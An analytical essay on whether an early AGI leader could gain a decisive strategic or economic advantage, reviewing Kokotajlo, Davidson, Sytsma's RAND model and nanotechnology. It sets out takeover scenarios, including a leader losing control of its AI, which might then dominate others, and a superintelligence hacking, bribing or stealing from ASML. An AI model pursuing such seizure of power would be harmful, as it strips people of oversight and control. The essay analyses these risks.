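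The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that there will be an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because real research is harder than benchmarks and developers need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace. He uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. They therefore disagree about measurements, and AI companies could largely settle the disagreement by publishing more data. Naam also asks for better data, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

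The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in the introduction that Naam's case rests on many assumptions. Smith remained agnostic, but thought AI would look godlike by 2040 whether or not there was an intelligence explosion.

Jaffe and Sherburn's paper, which appeared a month later, adds TasteVal's figure for AI's research judgment, which Cunningham and colleagues had left out of their 9 per cent estimate. With this figure included, the loop sustains itself across most of the range of plausible assumptions, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of spending. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over the remaining human work, and the agents' failure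 at open-ended research suggests that it can't yet.

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would widen the gap between projects, because it amplifies the progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips. If every 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of p per cent, the total gain is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a p of about 0.58, which makes progress 2.4 times as fast as without feedback. Naam's corresponds to a p of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes it 11 to 25 per cent faster. If efficiency would double every six months without feedback, a six-month lead would make a project about five times as efficient as its rival under Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and a little over twice as efficient under Naam's.

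## Would projects that arrive later catch up?

A project that reaches AGI six months late may face a leader with far better software. Its chance of catching up depends on how quickly it can copy the leader's discoveries and how much the leader can build in those six months. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated both questions in 2025, and Kokotajlo's argument goes back to an essay he wrote in 2019.

### Thirty years ahead

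In an essay that AI Impacts published in September 2019, Kokotajlo granted Christiano's gradualism and assumed that the transition to advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving at once. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

His evidence comes from military history. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance against the whole world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years could put a project equally far ahead.

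Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets better, because it has far fewer people than a national economy and would need to keep them for only a few years. He didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as common just because research had sped up. The project could also afford not to sell its discoveries for a while. DeepMind, for example, was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

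A common objection is that the leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to stay ahead. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use every published discovery plus its own secret ones. In this model, the project with the most secret discoveries knows more than any other, even if the others together discover far more.

The historical comparison is weaker than the model. The world of 1910 could hardly have supplied the fuel and spare parts that Germany's 1939 tanks needed, and the United States lost Afghanistan despite invading with weapons decades ahead of the Taliban's. The essay also overstates a six-month lead by equating it with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. A speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes it 5 to 50 years, and five years wouldn't have been enough.

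### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo found a worse problem himself. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is keeping 300 secret. A rival that relies on published work needs three years to learn as much as the leader knows today. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. But Kokotajlo thought a project would need a three-year lead to dominate at that speed. It would need ten times as many secrets, which he thought almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

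He compares the projects to two identical cars on a motorway slip road. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when every project keeps everything secret. Published discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public sources, its lead still grows slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in time.

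Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but did not conclude that dominance was impossible. He thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. The corporation wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control through lobbying and activism. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could.

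The correction helps followers only as long as ideas keep spreading from the leading projects. If those projects stop publishing and selling their best work once they have AGI, a constant time lag turns into a growing gap in capability.

### Outgrowing the world

Davidson, writing for Forethought in August 2025, asked whether one country could dominate without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster than the rest. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one's advantage never changes. After AGI, a country could turn output into more workers, in the form of robots and chips, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with hyperbolic growth:

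Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. For example, suppose two countries have outputs of 100 and 50, and k is set so that the larger one starts out growing at 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
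| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

A few months after year 33 the formula gives infinite output, so it has to fail before then. Until it does, the smaller country follows the same curve as the larger one, a fixed number of years behind. In a footnote, Forethought gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger, which at 3 per cent growth puts it about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's output 128 times larger. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead like this that grows until rivals can't recover.

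Davidson then considers how trade could stop it. Countries trade, so the economy that matters is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without allies. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. But Britain started at 1 per cent, which left it much more room to grow, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that starts at 25 per cent. An alliance would be easier, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

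Davidson thinks supply chains are a smaller obstacle. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it might accept a few bad months in exchange for permanent dominance. It could also cut its ties gradually. Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of them would later break away and outgrow the rest, but Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could prevent that.

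He takes diffusion more seriously. Followers can copy what leaders have to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, even the graph it published showing that performance rose with computing time made similar systems easier to build. Robots and phones are even harder to keep secret, because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

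Ordinary business would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by directing, for example, German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, and they would build the next generation there. Each sale would enrich the American seller but reduce America's future share of the world economy, and no single company has a reason to care about that share. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid such sales, which would make the country poorer for a time.

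Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. They also report the reply that AGI might overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, so past delays could be a poor guide. Even then, adoption would be faster where there were already factories to convert.

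### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the comments on the post. He argued that leaking, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed because people do them. If engineers need two years to buy a foreign machine, work out how it was made and produce their own version, and the leading country's technology is advancing 100 times as fast as normal, the copy will be 200 years of normal progress behind when it goes on sale. He also expected spying to stop once AIs do all the research inside a data centre, because there would be no human researchers left to bribe or hire away.

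Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. If AI can design a machine from scratch 100 times as fast, it should also be able to copy one 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo was picturing followers with human engineers, while Davidson was picturing followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's. In Davidson's scenario, the United States reaches superintelligence first, China gets there six months later, and European companies use AI from both. A six-month gap is realistic, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

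Kokotajlo thought that AI six months out of date would be of little use to the Europeans. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI has sped up algorithmic progress 100-fold, a project six months behind still has nothing as good as the best human researchers. Davidson largely agreed, if takeoff is that fast. He equated the software gap in that scenario to having something like 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter. That is a far bigger advantage than America has had over China in the past 70 years, and he agreed that Germany might then copy too slowly to keep up.

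But German companies might be able to use the leader's AI. If two American projects were equally advanced, competition would push both to sell access, and German customers could use it to copy American products. A single project that developed all the new technology itself would have good reason to refuse to sell access. If it only sold AI to other businesses, it would gain by selling to Germans as well, unless the American government stopped it. Several leading projects would therefore help followers everywhere, though the followers would still depend on the leaders' AI.

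### When software levels off

Davidson's main reply was that followers may have time to catch up. A software intelligence explosion has to run out of improvements eventually, and soon afterwards the followers will have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories still need many years to multiply, the followers can start building while most of the construction is still to come.

Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up, or nearly, if events happened in that order, but he expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time the followers had made up their six-month lag, the leader would own more than half of the world's capital, weighted by how useful it was for further growth, and could cut them off and outgrow them.

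He illustrated this by supposing that Israel were six months ahead of the United States. Israel would sell software, medicines and films to the world and spend the money on raw materials. While American companies were still converting factories to make their first robots, Israeli ones would be mass-producing advanced robots and weapons. With progress 100 times as fast as normal, six months would equal 50 years of advances in military technology. But he admitted that the Americans would probably catch up quickly, because he had given Israel 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much.

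Even with 50 years' worth of weapon designs, Israel would still have to build the weapons, and what it could build in six months depends on its factories.

Followers might need longer than six months to catch up, however, even if the leader stopped improving altogether. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying:

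follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. Copying is quick when the follower has a lot to learn and slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + u) / δ months

where u is the amount of progress that came from copying, divided by the amount that came from the follower's own research, at the moment the leader stopped. Suppose copying closes 13.3 per cent of the gap in the first month and the follower's own research closes 3.4 per cent. At that combined pace the follower would need six months. But the copying slows, so after six months almost a third of the gap remains, and the follower needs twelve months to close it.

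The twelve months is an input to Gan's calculation, which starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lag and the catch-up time and infers that about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying. The catch-up time depends heavily on chips. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. If the leader slows down without stopping, copying alone never closes the gap, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. To catch up, it also has to do research faster than the leader.

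The leader might therefore have a year to build physical power with superior AI if the latecomer has few chips, but less than six months if the latecomer has plenty.

### How fast would factories have to double?

According to Davidson, the disagreement depended on whether the leader could own more than half of the world's physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. If it could, he agreed that it would outgrow everyone. That would require capital to double in less than about three months, very soon after the software takeoff. Davidson found it hard to know whether this would happen, but Kokotajlo was more confident that it would.

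The formula for the software gap also gives the industrial value of a head start. If a leader and a follower begin with equal factories, and the leader starts expanding L months earlier, its output will be larger by a factor of

2^(L/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. A six-month head start gives the leader 1.4 times the follower's output if D is a year, 4 times if D is three months and 64 times if D is one month. The first of these is an advantage a follower could live with, while the last would probably be decisive.

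Starting positions aren't equal, though, and the three-month threshold applies only to a large economy. The next table shows how fast the leader's capital would have to double for the leader to own more than everyone else combined after six months, if nobody else's capital grew.

| Leader's share of the world's capital at the start | Growth needed | Longest doubling time that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
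| 25 per cent | 3 times | 3.8 months |
| 20 per cent | 4 times | 3 months |
| 1 per cent | 99 times | 4 weeks |
| 0.25 per cent (a company with $1 trillion) | 400 times | 3 weeks |

A country the size of the United States or China might manage with a doubling time of three months. A small country like Israel would need one closer to three or four weeks, and so would a company, unless it could use its host country's factories.

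Even a doubling time of three months is very fast by the standards of the earlier estimates. It would require each unit of factories, mines and power stations to produce about 5.5 new units a year if construction took three months, or 11 if it took six. Binder's model of an automated economy with today's technology gives about 0.8 new units a year. He thinks a robot economy could double in four to eight months by choosing better among known methods, so three months isn't absurd as an eventual speed. But that estimate describes an economy already rebuilt around robots. The leader would start with today's factories and waiting lists for gears, turbines and transformers, and might wait through its whole head start for the first deliveries.

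The six-month lead could become more valuable later. Suppose both sides start equal and follow the same path six months apart, with a doubling time that begins at one year and halves after every three doublings. The leader's output is 1.4 times the follower's for the first three years. The ratio reaches 2 after three and a half years, 4 after five, and 8 after five and a half. This could happen even if both sides had equally good AI, because the leader would have learned to make better machines by building more of them. The follower could stop the ratio from growing by copying those machines, since its capital would then double as fast as the leader's. It would have several years to do so before the gap became large.

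This learning from experience is also why Davidson first thought a company had to overtake the rest of the world before others got AGI. If the others still own more capital when they get AGI, their next doubling will produce more machines than the company has ever made. They will learn more from it, and from then on have both more capital and faster growth. He later saw two weaknesses in this reasoning. Smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and the company would have built its machines in several generations, each better than the last, while the latecomers built theirs all at once.

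Davidson therefore revised his estimate of how a single company might outgrow the world. In the most plausible version, the company now has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital instead of $1 trillion, and robots that double in number every month when the software explosion ends and faster after that. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company's capital would reach $16 trillion in six months, or 4 per cent of the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, its capital would pass $400 trillion in about five and a half months, but the last doublings would take less than four days each. Davidson would still bet against a single company outgrowing the world.

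### Suppliers that could wait

The leader would build faster with help from experienced manufacturers, which could ask for a large share of the proceeds. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips, would be in a similar position. A leader that tried to do without these companies would lose time, and the follower could narrow the gap by working with them.

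Kokotajlo doubted that this would delay a superintelligence for long. He said it could hack ASML and steal its data, buy the company, bribe its staff to change employers, or pay its suppliers enough to build rival machines in less than six months. Davidson answered that the important data is on offline computers and in people's heads. ASML's plant also took many years of its suppliers' output to build, so even a much more efficient newcomer would need months to replicate it.

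Davidson seems right about the machines, since money can't buy parts that nobody has made yet. The hostile takeover is the more worrying suggestion, though the Dutch government would object. In any case, ASML has bargaining power only if there is a follower it can wait for. Davidson conceded that if the leader could keep everyone else from superintelligence for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would have to accept the leader's terms. He said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

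Foreign governments would have some leverage too, because they can tax whatever the leader builds on their soil. Kokotajlo replied that the tax revenue might not buy much, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and could refuse to sell the second-best to anyone who might use them to compete.

### How large a lead does dominance need?

A leading project can stay ahead of its followers without being able to dominate them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. (They count a system as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) A project at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case being first isn't enough and the leader has to get far ahead. Advocates of a race tend to assume instead that some level gives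 its owner power over everyone below it.

They give several reasons why that would be hard. Military strength depends partly on the number of weapons, which better software alone doesn't increase. Followers can distil the leader's models or steal them. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state, and they couldn't reach level four or five within a few months. A state about to fall permanently behind might also resort to sabotage or missiles.

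Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, and that AI might improve the leader's security as well as the thieves' skills. They add that a very fast intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have won. That is a good reason not to race, but it wouldn't help the followers, because the AI itself might dominate them.

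Some followers could also resist the leader's control without catching up. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument to Davidson in an exchange Davidson posted below his article. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended heavily on the size of its economy, but for nuclear powers it no longer does. Winter-Levy concluded that even explosive economic growth would give the leader little power over nuclear powers as long as deterrence held.

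Davidson called this an oversight in his article and gave two replies. First, a country that had outgrown the rest could settle space and leave Russia and North Korea with a tiny fraction of all resources, without defeating them. Second, an economic lead that large would bring a technological lead, which would probably let the country disable their weapons at some point. He admitted the second reply was more speculative. It also implies that the leader would become dominant only some way into the industrial build-out, which would give a nuclear-armed follower more time to catch up. A rival company has no nuclear deterrent and would have to rely on its government's.

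## What does a model of two competing economies show?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether a leader would pull ahead faster than its rivals could copy it. Sytsma's RAND model combines both processes in one set of equations for two economies that use AGI, a leader and a follower. Sytsma uses it to ask when the leader gains a self-reinforcing lead, or decisive economic advantage. This is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because an economy could permanently outgrow its rival without being able to make it obey.

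### How the gaps feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the economies. Technology is how much each worker, human or AI, can produce. Deployment is how much of the economy's work AI does. Hardware is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two levels are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a leader that had four times the follower's level would then have sixteen times.

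The three gaps change each year as follows:

Change in technology gap = φ + λ₁x + βz

Change in deployment gap = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h)

Change in hardware gap = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, meaning the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware lead allows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| x, z, h | Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware | The model calculates them |
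| y | Gap in income per person | The model calculates it |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Extra yearly growth of each gap during the leader's head start | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | How fast the technology gap fades (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much experience from deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
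| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Suppose the head start is over and only λ₁ affects the technology gap. If λ₁ is −0.25, the gap halves about every 2.8 years. If the leader's technology starts out four times as good as its rival's, it will be only twice as good after 2.8 years and 1.4 times as good after 5.5. If λ₁ is +0.1, the gap doubles about every seven years, and the same leader's technology will be sixteen times as good after seven years.

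Deployment complicates this, because the leader's AI improves with use, and better AI is worth using more widely. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and deployment both shrink only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

A positive λ₁ always breaks the condition on the right, since λ₂ is negative, so the lead grows, however slowly. But the lead can also grow when λ₁ is negative. In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in three and a half years on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, while λ₁λ₂ is only 0.04. Because each gap feeds the other, both double about once a year. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel.

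### Scarce hardware

A leader in this position would soon run short of chips and data centres. Its deployment could then get no further ahead than its hardware, so h takes the place of z in the technology equation. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead now shrinks only if

λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

In the flywheel example, λ₃ is also −0.2 and μ is 0.1. The lead still grows, but it takes four and a half years to double instead of one. So the shortage slows the leader at first but later protects its lead, because the leader's higher income buys hardware that the follower can't afford, and without hardware the follower can't get the experience that would improve its AI.

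This protection depends on heavy investment. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the lead would fade if μ were below about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale corresponds to an economy investing roughly 3.6 per cent of its GDP in AI infrastructure each year. In late 2025, the world was spending about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure, or 0.4 per cent of world GDP. A leader would lose its advantage in this example if it invested only at that rate, but would keep it if it invested on the scale of a wartime mobilisation.

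### The simulation

Nobody has measured most of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. In half the runs capital is "fast", meaning factories and equipment adjust at once to better technology. In the other half it is "slow" and builds up through ordinary saving.

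φ, ξ and ψ widen the three gaps during a head start, and afterwards they fade. For example, if φ is 0.5, a one-year head start leaves the leader's technology about 65 per cent better than the follower's.

| Head start | Lead fades (fast capital) | Lead fades (slow capital) | Hundredfold income gap (fast capital) | Hundredfold income gap (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
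| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. The coefficients determine whether the gaps grow or shrink, while the head start only sets their initial size and so affects how soon a growing gap becomes extreme. If λ₁ is 0.25, φ is 0.5 and deployment plays no part, a three-month head start creates a technology gap of about 0.125, which takes 14 years to become hundredfold. A 24-month head start creates a gap of about 1, which takes six years.

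To open a hundredfold income gap in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the two economies had equal populations and the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income.

In the remaining 16 to 38 per cent of runs (the share depends on the head start and type of capital), the lead grows but does not reach a hundredfold. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages too, because the gap would keep widening. But the leader in these runs is hardly dominant, since after 20 years it is on average only 30 per cent richer than the other economy.

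Of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent have a positive λ₁. These runs take about ten years on average, and Sytsma reports that the fastest take about three. The other 82 runs reach the gap by accumulation, with a median of about 14.5 years. In 80 of them the leader turns its income into hardware, and in the other two the development flywheel works alone. The flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage before the gap gets that large.

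### What late intervention achieves

Sytsma also simulated two policies that followers adopt only once the leader is five times as rich as they are. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its construction of hardware. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

Strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs where λ₁ is negative, though there are only about 80 such runs. Where λ₁ is positive, it prevents the gap in 11.5 per cent of runs and delays it by a little over a year in the rest. Containment prevents the gap in only 19 per cent of the negative runs and less than 1 per cent of the positive ones. Strong denial works better if the follower starts while the gap is still small, when it prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of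 the self-reinforcing cases.

The success rate against self-reinforcing technology is low largely because Sytsma tested a weak policy. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06. Positive values of λ₁ run up to 0.5, so that cut would turn about 12 per cent of them negative, which is close to the share of runs that the policy rescues. The match is partly coincidence, because other coefficients change too, but a policy that cut λ₁ by 0.2 would surely have rescued many more runs. The model can't show whether a follower could achieve either cut against an economy five times as rich, or how the leader would retaliate.

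### How much the assumptions decide

The percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma gives every value of λ₁ between −0.30 and 0.50 the same chance, so λ₁ is positive in about 62 per cent of the draws, and the lead must grow in all of those. The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. The product βρ averages 0.25, whereas λ₁λ₂ can't exceed 0.11 when both are negative, so the flywheel usually makes the lead grow unless hardware is scarce. Sytsma chose the ranges for β and ρ because there was no evidence to narrow them.

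Separating the runs by the sign of λ₁ is more informative. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive value, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reach a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 do, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. Someone who accepts the rest of the model and gives self-reinforcement a one-in-ten chance should therefore put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent. At nine in ten, the figure is about 71 per cent. The simulation does not help settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but it shows how much the chance of a hundredfold gap depends on the answer.

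The upper limit for λ₁ has a weak basis. Sytsma takes Eth and Davidson's figure that software efficiency doubles every six months and assumes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast. Half of the gain counts towards technology in general, and a quarter of that half is unavailable to the follower. The result is a growth advantage of about 0.53 a year, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5 and uses for λ₁.

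But λ₁ multiplies the gap, so a λ₁ of 0.5 gives the leader a growth advantage of 0.5 a year only when the gap is 1, which means its technology is 2.7 times as good. If its technology were a hundred times as good, the same λ₁ would make its relative advantage grow tenfold in a year. A steady growth advantage should be represented by φ instead. Starting from a gap of 0.5, the leader would then need nearly eight years to reach a hundredfold advantage, compared with about four and a half if λ₁ is 0.5. It would still end up far ahead, but only if its growth advantage lasted that long.

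It might not, because the calculation assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, and a follower that reaches AGI would have automated it too. The follower could still fall further behind if both were accelerating along the same path, but the gap would grow as it does when λ₁ is 0.5 only if the leader's rate of progress doubled every 17 months throughout the simulation.

The model's most doubtful assumption is therefore that its coefficients stay constant. If software improves rapidly and then levels off, λ₁ might be 0.5 for two years and −0.25 after that. A leader that began 1.65 times ahead would reach a lead of 3.9 times, then fall back to about 2 times within three more years. Sytsma acknowledges that relationships could change over time, and that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would settle at a very large size instead of growing forever.

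### Evidence on how quickly gaps close

At the other end of the range, the fastest fading Sytsma allows is −0.30 a year, based on studies of how quickly the results of past research lose their value. AI developers seem to have been catching up faster than that. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53 per cent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 per cent and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. These rates are equivalent to a coefficient between −0.35 and −0.50 a year.

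The tenth-ranked model isn't always from the same developer, however, and it could move closer to the top simply because more companies, or the leader itself, had released good models. Raman and colleagues partly address this problem by counting developers, and find 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader as before. Votes on chatbot answers are still a narrow measure, because people may stop noticing improvements that matter a great deal for research or factory design.

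Copying is much faster in Gan's model, where it closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. That is equivalent to a λ₁ of about −1.3 a year and would halve the gap in six and a half months. This rough figure applies only to AI capability, whereas Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, including machines that take longer to copy than software. Even so, the headline results depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. If it ran from −1.3 to 0.5, only 28 per cent of draws would be positive, and the share of runs with a hundredfold gap would fall from half to about a quarter.

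Copying can make a lead tolerable without eliminating it. In Gan's model, a leader that keeps doing more research than the follower settles at a steady distance ahead, equal to its yearly research advantage divided by the rate of copying. The same calculation works in Sytsma's technology equation if φ never dies away. With φ at 0.5, the leader's technology ends up 7.4 times as good as the follower's if λ₁ is −0.25, but only about 1.5 times as good if λ₁ is −1.3.

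Another simulation, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), compares the United States and China and is more hopeful for the follower. The United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly assists human workers. Once AI produces goods and services independently, output depends more on the number and capability of each country's AI agents, and China narrows the gap and might overtake. This result relies on Chinese agents continuing to increase quickly in number and ability, so it is no more a forecast than Sytsma's. But it shows that a model in which AI substitutes for workers, as in Sytsma's, needn't favour the country that starts ahead.

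### A follower that arrives within two years

Sytsma's head starts cover most of the lags between today's leading developers. But both economies in the model have AGI from the first day, so a three-month head start means that the follower grows more slowly for three months, rather than reaching AGI three months later. The largest technology gap that a head start can create directly is about sevenfold, after two years. If the leader's software were doubling every nine days, a follower would be further behind than that within a month. The model therefore better suits slower takeoffs, in which the leader is clearly ahead but still comparable when a follower arrives.

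A follower two years behind would usually arrive long before the gap became extreme. A self-reinforcing lead takes ten years on average to become hundredfold, and the build-out itself might last 4.5 to 13 years. Arriving earlier improves the follower's chances only somewhat. With fast capital, cutting the head start from 24 months to three lowers the share of hundredfold gaps from 62 to 46 per cent. Changing the sign of λ₁ makes a much bigger difference, so access to the leader's discoveries could be worth more to this follower than arriving a year earlier.

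A long build-out wouldn't reverse a self-reinforcing lead either. With slow capital, better technology and deployment initially produce only 70 per cent of their full effect on the income gap. The rest comes as the leader builds more factories and equipment, and about half of it appears in the first ten years if a tenth of the capital wears out each year. This gives the follower more time, but the technology gap keeps growing. The model covers only this pace and the instant adjustment of fast capital, so it leaves out the case in which automated factories double every year or so. As Davidson argued, such growth could itself favour the larger economy.

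Sytsma's model also has no third countries, alliances or military force. In the real world, a follower might pool its hardware with others or copy from several rivals at once, and a leader might attack before its economic advantage was complete. The model describes whole economies, so its results apply more to the United States and China than to two American companies, which buy from the same suppliers, hire from the same workforce and answer to the same government.

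## Could the window be cut short?

The build-out estimate of 4.5 to 13 years depends on the leader having to build many more ordinary factories before it can dominate anyone. A superintelligence might instead invent a much faster way to make things. The leader might also stop its rivals, or take control using existing money, workers and equipment. Governments could merge, restrict or sabotage AI projects long before anyone had a robot economy.

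### A shortcut through nanotechnology

The faster way to make things that people usually propose is molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble materials and machines with every atom in its planned place. It doesn't exist, and Umbrello and Baum (2018) warn in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that it may not be feasible. If it is, very small machines might copy themselves very quickly. One gram of machines that doubled every day would grow to a million tonnes in 40 days, given enough energy and raw materials. Inventing the first machine would then take up most of the window.

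Yudkowsky is confident that a superintelligence could invent nanotechnology. He relies on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, and treats its calculations as a lower limit on what nanomachines could do. He also cites his own 2008 prediction that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Some people doubted this, but in 2020 a far weaker AI, AlphaFold 2, largely did it. During his debate with Hanson, he suggested that an AI might reach nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins online, with a 72-hour turnaround.

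Drexler's calculations describe finished machines. They don't show how many failed attempts lie between today's laboratories and the first working machine, and the window depends on that number. AlphaFold is also mixed evidence, because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Nobody has a similar collection of measurements for Drexler's machines, so an AI would have to rely more on simulation or new experiments. With the most accurate standard methods, the computing time for a chemical simulation grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of particles, so a million times more computing power would allow a simulation only about seven times larger. Approximate methods need much less computing time, but somebody has to check them against experiments.

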